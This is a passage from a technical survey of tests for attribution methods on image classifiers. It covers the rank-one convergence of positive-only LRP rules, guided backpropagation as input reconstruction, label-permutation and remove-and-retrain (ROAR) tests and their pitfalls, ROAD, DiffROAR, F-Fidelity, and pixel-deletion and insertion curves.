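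*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits Sixt and colleagues with this check, but Nie, Zhang and Patel had already made the comparison in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they measured the distance between the maps for two random classes. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. A random network cannot tell a cat from a dog, so a large distance shows only that the map depends on which output the tester explains. A small distance may be correct if the two classes rely on the same parts of the picture, as two similar breeds of dog might, but this is much less likely to explain near-identical maps for classes picked at random.

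### Sending two random vectors down

Sixt and colleagues' second test, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), looks inside the backward pass. The tester picks a layer, replaces its relevance with a vector v₁ of random numbers and propagates that vector down by the method's own rules. The tester then repeats this with an independent random vector v₂. At each lower layer l, the two results r_l(v₁) and r_l(v₂) have the cosine similarity

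$$\cos=\frac{r_l(v_1)\cdot r_l(v_2)}{\lVert r_l(v_1)\rVert\,\lVert r_l(v_2)\rVert}.$$

Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the similarity starts near 0. If it rises to 1, the vectors have become parallel, and the relevance passed down from the upper layers can change only the map's strength and sign. Plotting the similarity layer by layer shows where this happens. An explanation made of pure noise would pass this test, as it would pass weight randomisation.

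### Why different classes end up with the same map

For many methods, each step of the backward pass is a multiplication by a matrix. The entry in row i and column k is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit i in the layer below. Under the version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions, called α1β0 or the z⁺ rule, this share is

$$Z_{ik}=\frac{\max(0,\,a_iw_{ik})}{\sum_h\max(0,\,a_hw_{hk})},$$

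where a is an activation and w a weight. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1 because each unit hands down all its relevance. Suppose a network has two units in every layer and the same matrix at every step:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of class A starts with the relevance (1, 0) and an explanation of class B with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Gap in the first score | Cosine similarity |
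|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.9986 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.0081 | 0.9999 |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two vectors by 0.3. The entries of each vector always add up to 1, so the difference between the vectors has the form (d, −d), and multiplying it by Z gives (0.7d − 0.4d, 0.3d − 0.6d) = (0.3d, −0.3d). The vectors for both classes approach (4/7, 3/7). After 14 layers the gap would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers to record near 4/7.

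The four matrices multiplied together have the columns (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433), which are nearly the same. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector c has rank one and can be written as C = cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

$$Cv=c\,(\gamma\cdot v),$$

so the result is always c times a number. Rescaling the map for display removes the size of that number, and only its sign can still affect the picture.

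Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide class of non-negative matrices, which need not be identical or have columns that add up to 1. Let v₁, v₂, … be the columns of the product so far, scaled to length 1, and let sₙ be the smallest cosine similarity between any two of them. Multiplying by another matrix replaces the columns with mixtures Σaᵢvᵢ and Σbⱼvⱼ, in which no coefficient is negative. For the two new columns that are furthest apart,

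$$s_{n+1}\ \ge\ \frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j}\ \ge\ s_n.$$

The first step holds because a mixture is never longer than the sum of its coefficients, and the second because no product vᵢ · vⱼ is below sₙ, so the columns can never spread apart again. The rest of the proof shows that they become parallel if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. The identity matrix violates the last condition, since each unit then passes its relevance straight down without mixing.

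The theorem is about an infinite product of matrices, while VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights. But in a simulation with random non-negative matrices of roughly VGG-16's dimensions, the product's columns became parallel up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this convergence because they mix only neighbouring positions. With single-pixel filters, the vectors converge only within each position, so the upper layers can still make one region brighter than another.

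Negative entries invalidate the proof. Mixtures of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 always have a first score between 0.4 and 0.7, but the coefficients 2 and −1 give (1, 0), whose first score is outside that range. A method with negative entries may still converge, so Sixt and colleagues also had to measure convergence.

### Which methods converged

They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. They followed 1,000 paths through each network, using 200 validation images and five random vectors per image.

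| Method | What it passes back | Result of the CSC test |
|---|---|---|
| LRP α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Only positive contributions | Converges |
| LRP α2β1 | Positive contributions with weight 2, negative with weight 1 | Converges |
| LRP α5β4 | The same with weights 5 and 4 | Converges less strongly on VGG-16, with noisier maps |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Relevance along directions estimated from the data | Converges |
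| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad | The gradient without its negative or smallest values | Converges |
| Basic LRP rule | All contributions with their signs | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from a reference input | Does not converge |

The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all methods except the basic LRP rule, DeepLIFT and, in part, LRP α5β4. It was high even without a deep network, with a median above 0.999999 for LRP α1β0 on the small CIFAR-10 network. The evidence for PatternAttribution is only empirical, because Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge, and they tested only one set of estimated directions.

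DeepLIFT keeps separate accounts of positive and negative relevance but lets them exchange. For units whose activation lies above the reference, the positive account in the layer below is

$$r_l^{+}=(W^{+})^{T}r_{l+1}^{+}+(W^{-})^{T}r_{l+1}^{-},$$

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the layer's positive and negative weights. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, and an equivalent rule turns positive relevance negative. Sixt and colleagues then removed the exchange, so that positive relevance used only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. This altered DeepLIFT converged, as the theorem predicts. The experiment is good evidence that the exchange of signs protects DeepLIFT.

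Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because there are no correct maps to compare with and the usual test pictures show a single object. The fault may also do little harm in some applications. Their example is brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where small local features are enough to predict it and the image contains no competing evidence for another class.

### Guided backpropagation as a copy of the input

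The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because setting negative signals to zero is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. Nie and colleagues explain the method's behavior differently, as a partial reconstruction of the input image.

The analysis starts with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. Suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0), and the network has many filters of four kinds: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds respond positively to the patch, so only they stay active. If half the filters of each kind have an output weight of +1 and half have −1, the contributions of the active filters cancel in the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with a weight of −1, and the rest add up to a multiple of (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is proportional to the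 patch.

For a patch y and filters w drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation c, the average active filter likewise points towards the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\cdot\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\bigr]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Guided backpropagation gives these filters positive coefficients, so it reconstructs the patch whichever class is being explained. The gradient's coefficients average zero, so the result is noise. The reconstruction needs enough filters to average over, but fewer are needed when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1.

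Their experiments support this. With 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat, while the gradient produced noise. A network without convolutions gave a worse image with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network gave with 64 filters. Deconvolution, an older method that drops negative signals but does not account for which units were active, reconstructed the image only after Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region.

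Training makes the copy selective. The first layer of a trained network responds mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers but randomised its dense layers, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. These results fit Adebayo and colleagues' erratum. Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomised.

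The argument is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues explain why the class makes no difference by assuming that all units in the first dense layer send back nearly the same picture. They support this with two units whose weights have similar histograms, but a histogram does not show which weight belongs to which input. The better evidence is a picture of a panda that they altered very slightly until VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The gradient map changed a great deal, but this is less informative because gradients also fluctuate under tiny changes that don't affect the predicted class.

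### The verdict on LRP depends on the rule

LRP appears on both sides of the results table because it is a family of rules. In the earlier example, a unit with relevance 6 received inputs of 4 and −1.

| Rule | What it does | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (z) | Divides in proportion to the inputs | 8 and −2 |
| ε, with ε = 0.1 | Adds ε to the denominator to avoid division by almost zero | 7.74 and −1.94 |
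| γ, with γ = 0.25 | Multiplies positive inputs by 1 + γ first | 7.5 and −1.5 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | The same | 6.86 and −0.86 |
| α2β1 | Gives 2 × 6 to positive inputs and −1 × 6 to negative ones | 12 and −6 |
| α1β0 | Ignores negative inputs | 6 and 0 |

In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule is the same as gradient times input, so it shares that method's noise and its sensitivity to the class. As γ grows, the γ rule approaches α1β0. The convergence theorem requires matrices with no negative entries. Conservation of relevance does not cause the convergence. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that most LRP rules, including γ, have matrices whose columns add up to 1, and this is also true of the basic rule.

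Papers have sometimes recommended the rules that converge. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but that α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Stability is a doubtful reason to choose a rule here, because a map that barely depends on the upper layers will be stable. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives a better reason to limit negative contributions, which is that in practice a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings the scores closer to Shapley values. For text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends the ε rule with a small ε, which keeps the signs.

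For images, practitioners often use the basic rule in the dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that this helps only partly. On VGG-16, the map now depended on the dense layers, but they only made whole regions stronger or weaker and did not change the detail within each region. On ResNet-50, combining the rules did not prevent convergence across the whole image, because the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix information from the whole grid.

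Another remedy is to subtract one map from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found that LRP maps did not distinguish between classes. Their contrastive LRP computes a map for the chosen class, subtracts a map for its opposite and keeps the positive part. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) builds the opposite of "zebra" from the connections to every other class. In the two-unit example above, subtracting class B from class A after four layers leaves (0.0081, −0.0081), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling. The result is clearly specific to the class, but it magnifies a difference of less than 1%. Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps still converge. They also reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that LRP is insensitive to the class because it lacks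 the gradient's record of which units were active.

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, replied in 2022. They name Sixt and colleagues among those who would discard methods whose maps stay similar under randomisation, and argue that some similarity is justified because the lower layers are unchanged. This argument also applies to the random-class check, but it cannot justify nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog if the network uses different pixels for each. LRP's good occlusion scores do not rule out this problem either, because they are measured on the map for the predicted class, and in a picture of one object a map for any class could highlight the same regions.

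Binder and colleagues' LRP maps of VGG-16 also came from a different mixture of rules. They used the basic rule in the dense layers and decreased γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers, so negative relevance could still pass. Neither their maps nor Sixt and colleagues' results for α1β0 are enough to judge LRP as a whole. A study that uses LRP needs to state the rule for each layer, especially since descriptions of normal practice differ. Sarpong and Commey, for example, assign the γ rule to the upper layers.

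### SplitLRP

A variant from January 2026 shows how nearly a map can ignore the last layers. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained network f into two networks g and h that have no negative weights, with f = g − h. The split relies on the identity

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b,$$

which turns each subtraction inside the network into two streams that only add. Their method SplitLRP applies the ε rule to these streams. To check it, they replaced the weights of VGG-16's last three layers with random ones and compared the maps before and after.

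| Method | Histogram-of-gradients similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

SplitLRP's maps stayed almost identical by the first two measures, but judged by SSIM alone, the method would have seemed slightly more sensitive to the weights than integrated gradients. A change in contrast could explain the disagreement. Multiplying every score by 2.5 does not change the ranks or outlines, but it lowers SSIM to about 0.48 if the small constants in the formula are negligible.

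Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to exploding gradients. Without negative weights nothing cancels, and the values grow so much on the way back through the layers that changes in the last layers hardly affect the relevance. They do not mention convergence to rank one, although Sixt and colleagues' theorem on it also assumes non-negative matrices. The randomisation result is consistent with both explanations. Sending two random vectors through the split network would test for convergence by showing whether they become parallel.

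SplitLRP nevertheless located objects well. On VGG-16, the highest-scoring pixel from its best-scoring version lay on the labelled object in 87% of pictures, compared with 68% for LRP with γ = 0.25 traced back to the input. Yet that version's maps hardly depend on the layers that determine what the object is.

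## Retraining the model on changed data

Two tests change the data and train a second network, whereas weight randomisation changes the original network directly. In the label-permutation test, the tester shuffles the labels and compares the explanations for the two networks. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the tester deletes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how much less accurate the new network is than the original.

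### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label-permutation test alongside weight randomisation in 2018. They shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the pictures, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then generated explanations for this network and for one trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures. They ran the test with the small convolutional network and the multilayer perceptron, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

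| Method | Map from the network with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Changes visibly, but still highlights plausible parts of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Many signs change, but the shape of the input remains |

This test compares two networks that have both fitted their training data, one with real labels and the other with random labels, whereas weight randomisation compares a trained network with one whose weights have been scrambled. Retraining on random labels can therefore expose a method that reacts to training in general but not to what the network learned from the labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stayed the same when the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could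 not have explained how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

The results are less clear-cut than those of weight randomisation. Every map in this test changed to some degree, although Adebayo and colleagues write that some methods are independent of the training data. The evidence better supports their warning that a viewer could easily accept a map from integrated gradients as legitimate even though the network had learned nothing general. As with weight randomisation, some of the remaining similarity between maps may be correct, because an MNIST picture contains only the digit.

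A change in the map after the labels are shuffled is also hard to interpret, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different starting weights may produce different maps. A careful tester would measure that difference first, then check whether shuffling the labels produces a larger one.

### Why ROAR retrains the network

Deleting the highest-scoring pixels can be a misleading test because a photograph full of grey holes is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network was trained on. The network may fail because of the holes rather than the loss of the information in the deleted pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact pictures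 to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input.

ROAR therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the damaged training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.
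4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They used two controls that ignore the network: a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector).

| Method | Result compared with a random ranking |
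|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Worse, on all three datasets and at every level of deletion |
| SmoothGrad | Worse, and often worse than a single map without averaging |
| The three basic methods with every score squared | Slightly better |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them | Far better |
| VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps | Far better |

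The three basic methods also did no better than the Sobel filter. Without retraining, they had all seemed to work, because their deletions quickly lowered accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four were informative about the label. They deleted the other 12 first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

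This example can also be read as evidence against ROAR. All 16 features contained the same shared noise, and a fitted linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" ones to subtract that noise from the other four. In a smaller version, x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, so the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. By itself, x₂ carries no information about the label, but the model depends on it, so a faithful attribution has to give it credit. Part of the fall in accuracy without retraining therefore came from removing features the model used, and ROAR's result, though correct about the data, was wrong about the first model.

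### Two features with the same information

An example with two features illustrates the most damaging objection to ROAR. Both features, x₁ and x₂, equal the label, which is −1 or 1, and the model outputs the sign of x₁. The correct attribution assigns all importance to x₁ and none to x₂. Deleting a feature sets it to 0.

| Deleted feature | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of a retrained model |
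|---|---|---|
| x₁, which the model uses | 50% (guessing) | 100% |
| x₂, which the model ignores | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

After the tester deletes x₁, the retrained model learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR scores the correct attribution as worthless. An attribution that wrongly credits x₂ gets the same score. In this case, the cruder test without retraining gives the right answer.

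Hooker and colleagues knew of this problem and argued that testing several levels of deletion would reveal it, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone. Accuracy does drop sharply in the table, but at the same point whichever feature comes first. Testing several levels therefore shows that the data contain duplicates, but not which one the model used.

The 63.53% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels suggests that photographs contain many such duplicates. In the ROAR tests on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Tables can have the same problem. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests that combinations of the remaining columns may have replaced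 most of the deleted ones in one of its datasets. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains geometrically that the retrained model can still distinguish two classes if a single remaining coordinate separates them.

A failure under ROAR is therefore weak evidence against a method. Hooker and colleagues trust a drop in accuracy more, taking it as a good sign that the deleted pixels mattered to the original network. Even then, the score measures the accuracy of a series of new networks. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that ROAR does not directly assess the explanation of any particular input.

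### Class information in the shape of the hole

Deletion can also add information. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester deletes it and leaves a grey hole. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

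This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and x′ the picture after deletion and filling. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

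The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who can already see the filled picture. If the filling is a fixed colour, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and all of the second term counts towards the score.

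The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy makes the hole hard to see by replacing each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together.

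They then ranked eight attribution methods by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and again by deleting the lowest-scoring first. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
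| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step and called the resulting method ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

Agreement between two rankings doesn't prove that either is right. Rong and colleagues point out that the two orders may test different abilities, such as finding important pixels and finding irrelevant ones. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because retraining takes too much computation, but it deletes only the highest-scoring pixels. Its reason is that both orders give the same results, which a correlation of 0.58 does not support. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports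 results for both orders on three ImageNet classifiers, which is safer.

Few papers run ROAR on large datasets because it requires so many training runs. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets, half of them for a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of deleting them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, for 120 runs, and had to use CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of fidelity because it explicitly controls for off-distribution inputs.

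### Blurred maps score better

ROAR also favours maps whose high scores lie close together. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two pixel rankings that ignore the network, using bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset. A retrained network reached 62% accuracy after they deleted a random 90% of the pixels, but only 5% after they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to reconstruct the picture, while a large rectangle may remove the whole bird.

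Blurring an attribution map makes its mask more like a rectangle. It cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet when Song and colleagues blurred the maps, accuracy after retraining fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which is an improvement under ROAR. ROAD has the same bias: blurring improved its score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Across the unblurred maps, a simple measure of roughness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of deletion.

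This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels scattered over the picture. A compact map may still be correct, since the network may be using the object. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the maps next to the ROAR scores.

### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked pixels

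Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, replaced the comparison with a random ranking by a comparison within the same ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, uses two damaged copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top-ranked k% of each picture's pixels and deletes the rest, while the other keeps only the bottom-ranked k%. After training a new network on each copy,

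$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels the method ranks as least important are more useful for predicting the class than those it ranks as most important.

Shah and colleagues used it on plain gradients, ranked by absolute value. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes.

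| Data and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), multilayer perceptron | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST, multilayer perceptron | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes), ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

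Training against larger alterations raised the scores further. The plain gradient had passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, so a map can depend on the weights and labels and still rank pixels badly.

DiffROAR also measures what new networks can learn, and the shape of the mask can affect both of its terms. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on pictures with a planted digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, while those of ordinary networks also highlighted the part without it, apparently because the digit appeared there in other pictures. This supports the DiffROAR results without relying on retraining.

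### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep the benefit of retraining without training a new network for every attribution method. It fine-tunes a copy of the original network once, on inputs with randomly deleted parts, and uses that copy to test every method. The random masks contain no class information for the network to learn from. The test never deletes a larger share of the input than was deleted during fine-tuning.

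One study compared the tests themselves by mixing increasing amounts of noise into a map from a good method, which gave six versions with a known order of quality. The table shows the correlation between this known order and the order found by deleting high-scoring pixels, where −1 is a perfect result.

| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
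|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the six versions in almost exactly the reverse of their known order, with the noisiest maps rated best. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leaked class information and possible problems in training. The known order depends on the original map being good, but even if it isn't, it is hard to see how a map of pure noise could be the best of the six.

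In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another reason attribution methods do so badly on ROAR: it deletes the features with the highest positive scores first and leaves those with strongly negative scores in place. Suppose 100 pictures show pointed ears, 70 of them foxes and 30 cats. In the fox pictures the ears have high positive scores, so the tester deletes them. In the cat pictures the ears have negative scores because they count as evidence for a fox, so they stay. Before the deletion, 30% of the pictures with pointed ears showed cats. Now all of them do, so the ears have become a perfect sign of a cat.

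Ranking the pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, removes this error. But the error cannot explain everything, since Hooker and colleagues gained only a little by squaring the scores, which produces the same ranking. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and delete the rest, but Hooker and colleagues had already found that this hardly separated the methods. Cai and colleagues also make the test 100 times faster by retraining only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual number of passes. Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the original network, because those layers cannot learn to use features they did not use before.

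On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, another set of small photographs, integrated gradients ranked first in the new tests, although it had done worse than random deletion under ROAR. Cai and colleagues had expected this from theory and take it as confirmation. That reasoning is partly circular. Their tests also fill deleted pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour the method. But on an ImageNet transformer called SwinT, integrated gradients did hardly better than a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be almost flat along much of the path from the baseline, or that the effects of different pixels may cancel. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output.

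## Removing features and watching the output

Most fidelity tests require only the ability to change an input and see what the model returns. The tester removes some features from the input and compares the change in output with the change the attribution scores imply.

Most models accept only complete inputs, so in practice the tester removes a feature by overwriting it with a replacement value, such as grey for a pixel. The results depend heavily on that value.

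### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first

Bach and colleagues proposed the simplest version, pixel flipping, in the paper that introduced LRP. They took black-and-white images, flipped the pixels one by one, starting with the highest score, and recorded how the class score fell. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs and reduced the fall to one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions and L is the last step, then

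$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr),$$

averaged over all images. A good ordering makes the output fall early, so a higher AOPC is better.

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for an image, and two attributions rank the same three pixels differently.

| Ordering | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribution | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35 |
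| Second attribution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.275 |

Both end at 0.3 because the same pixels have been removed, and they differ only in the order of removal. The numbers fit a model in which the three pixels contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average AOPC over all six possible orderings is then 0.30, so the second attribution, at 0.275, did worse than chance. An AOPC is hard to interpret without that comparison, so Samek and colleagues report their results relative to random orderings.

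They overwrote 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, about 15.7% of each image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP scored highest on all three, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. On one dataset, whose photographs differed from those the network had been trained on, the gradient did worse than a random ordering. Several members of the team had also developed LRP, though they point out that the test doesn't use LRP's rule for conserving relevance.

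### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, that many papers now report together. Apart from the choice of steps and fill, deletion differs from AOPC only in averaging the remaining score instead of the drop, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In the example above, the first attribution has an AOPC of 0.35, so the average height of its deletion curve is 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better. For the same three pixels, the first ordering gives scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.65, and the second gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 0.575.

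Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on how plausible an explanation looks to people. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road scores well on deletion and insertion.

The insertion and deletion tests used different fills. The insertion test added pixels to a heavily blurred copy of the image, which produces fewer sharp borders than a plain canvas. On a plain canvas, the network may classify a patch that happens to be oval as a balloon. The deletion test replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good network can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

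The two tests often favour different methods. Vandersmissen and Oramas (*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, 2023) ran both on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, using the average colour as the fill. The last column subtracts deletion from insertion.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 | 0.367 |
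| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.165 | 0.327 |
| LRP | 0.440 | 0.076 | 0.364 |
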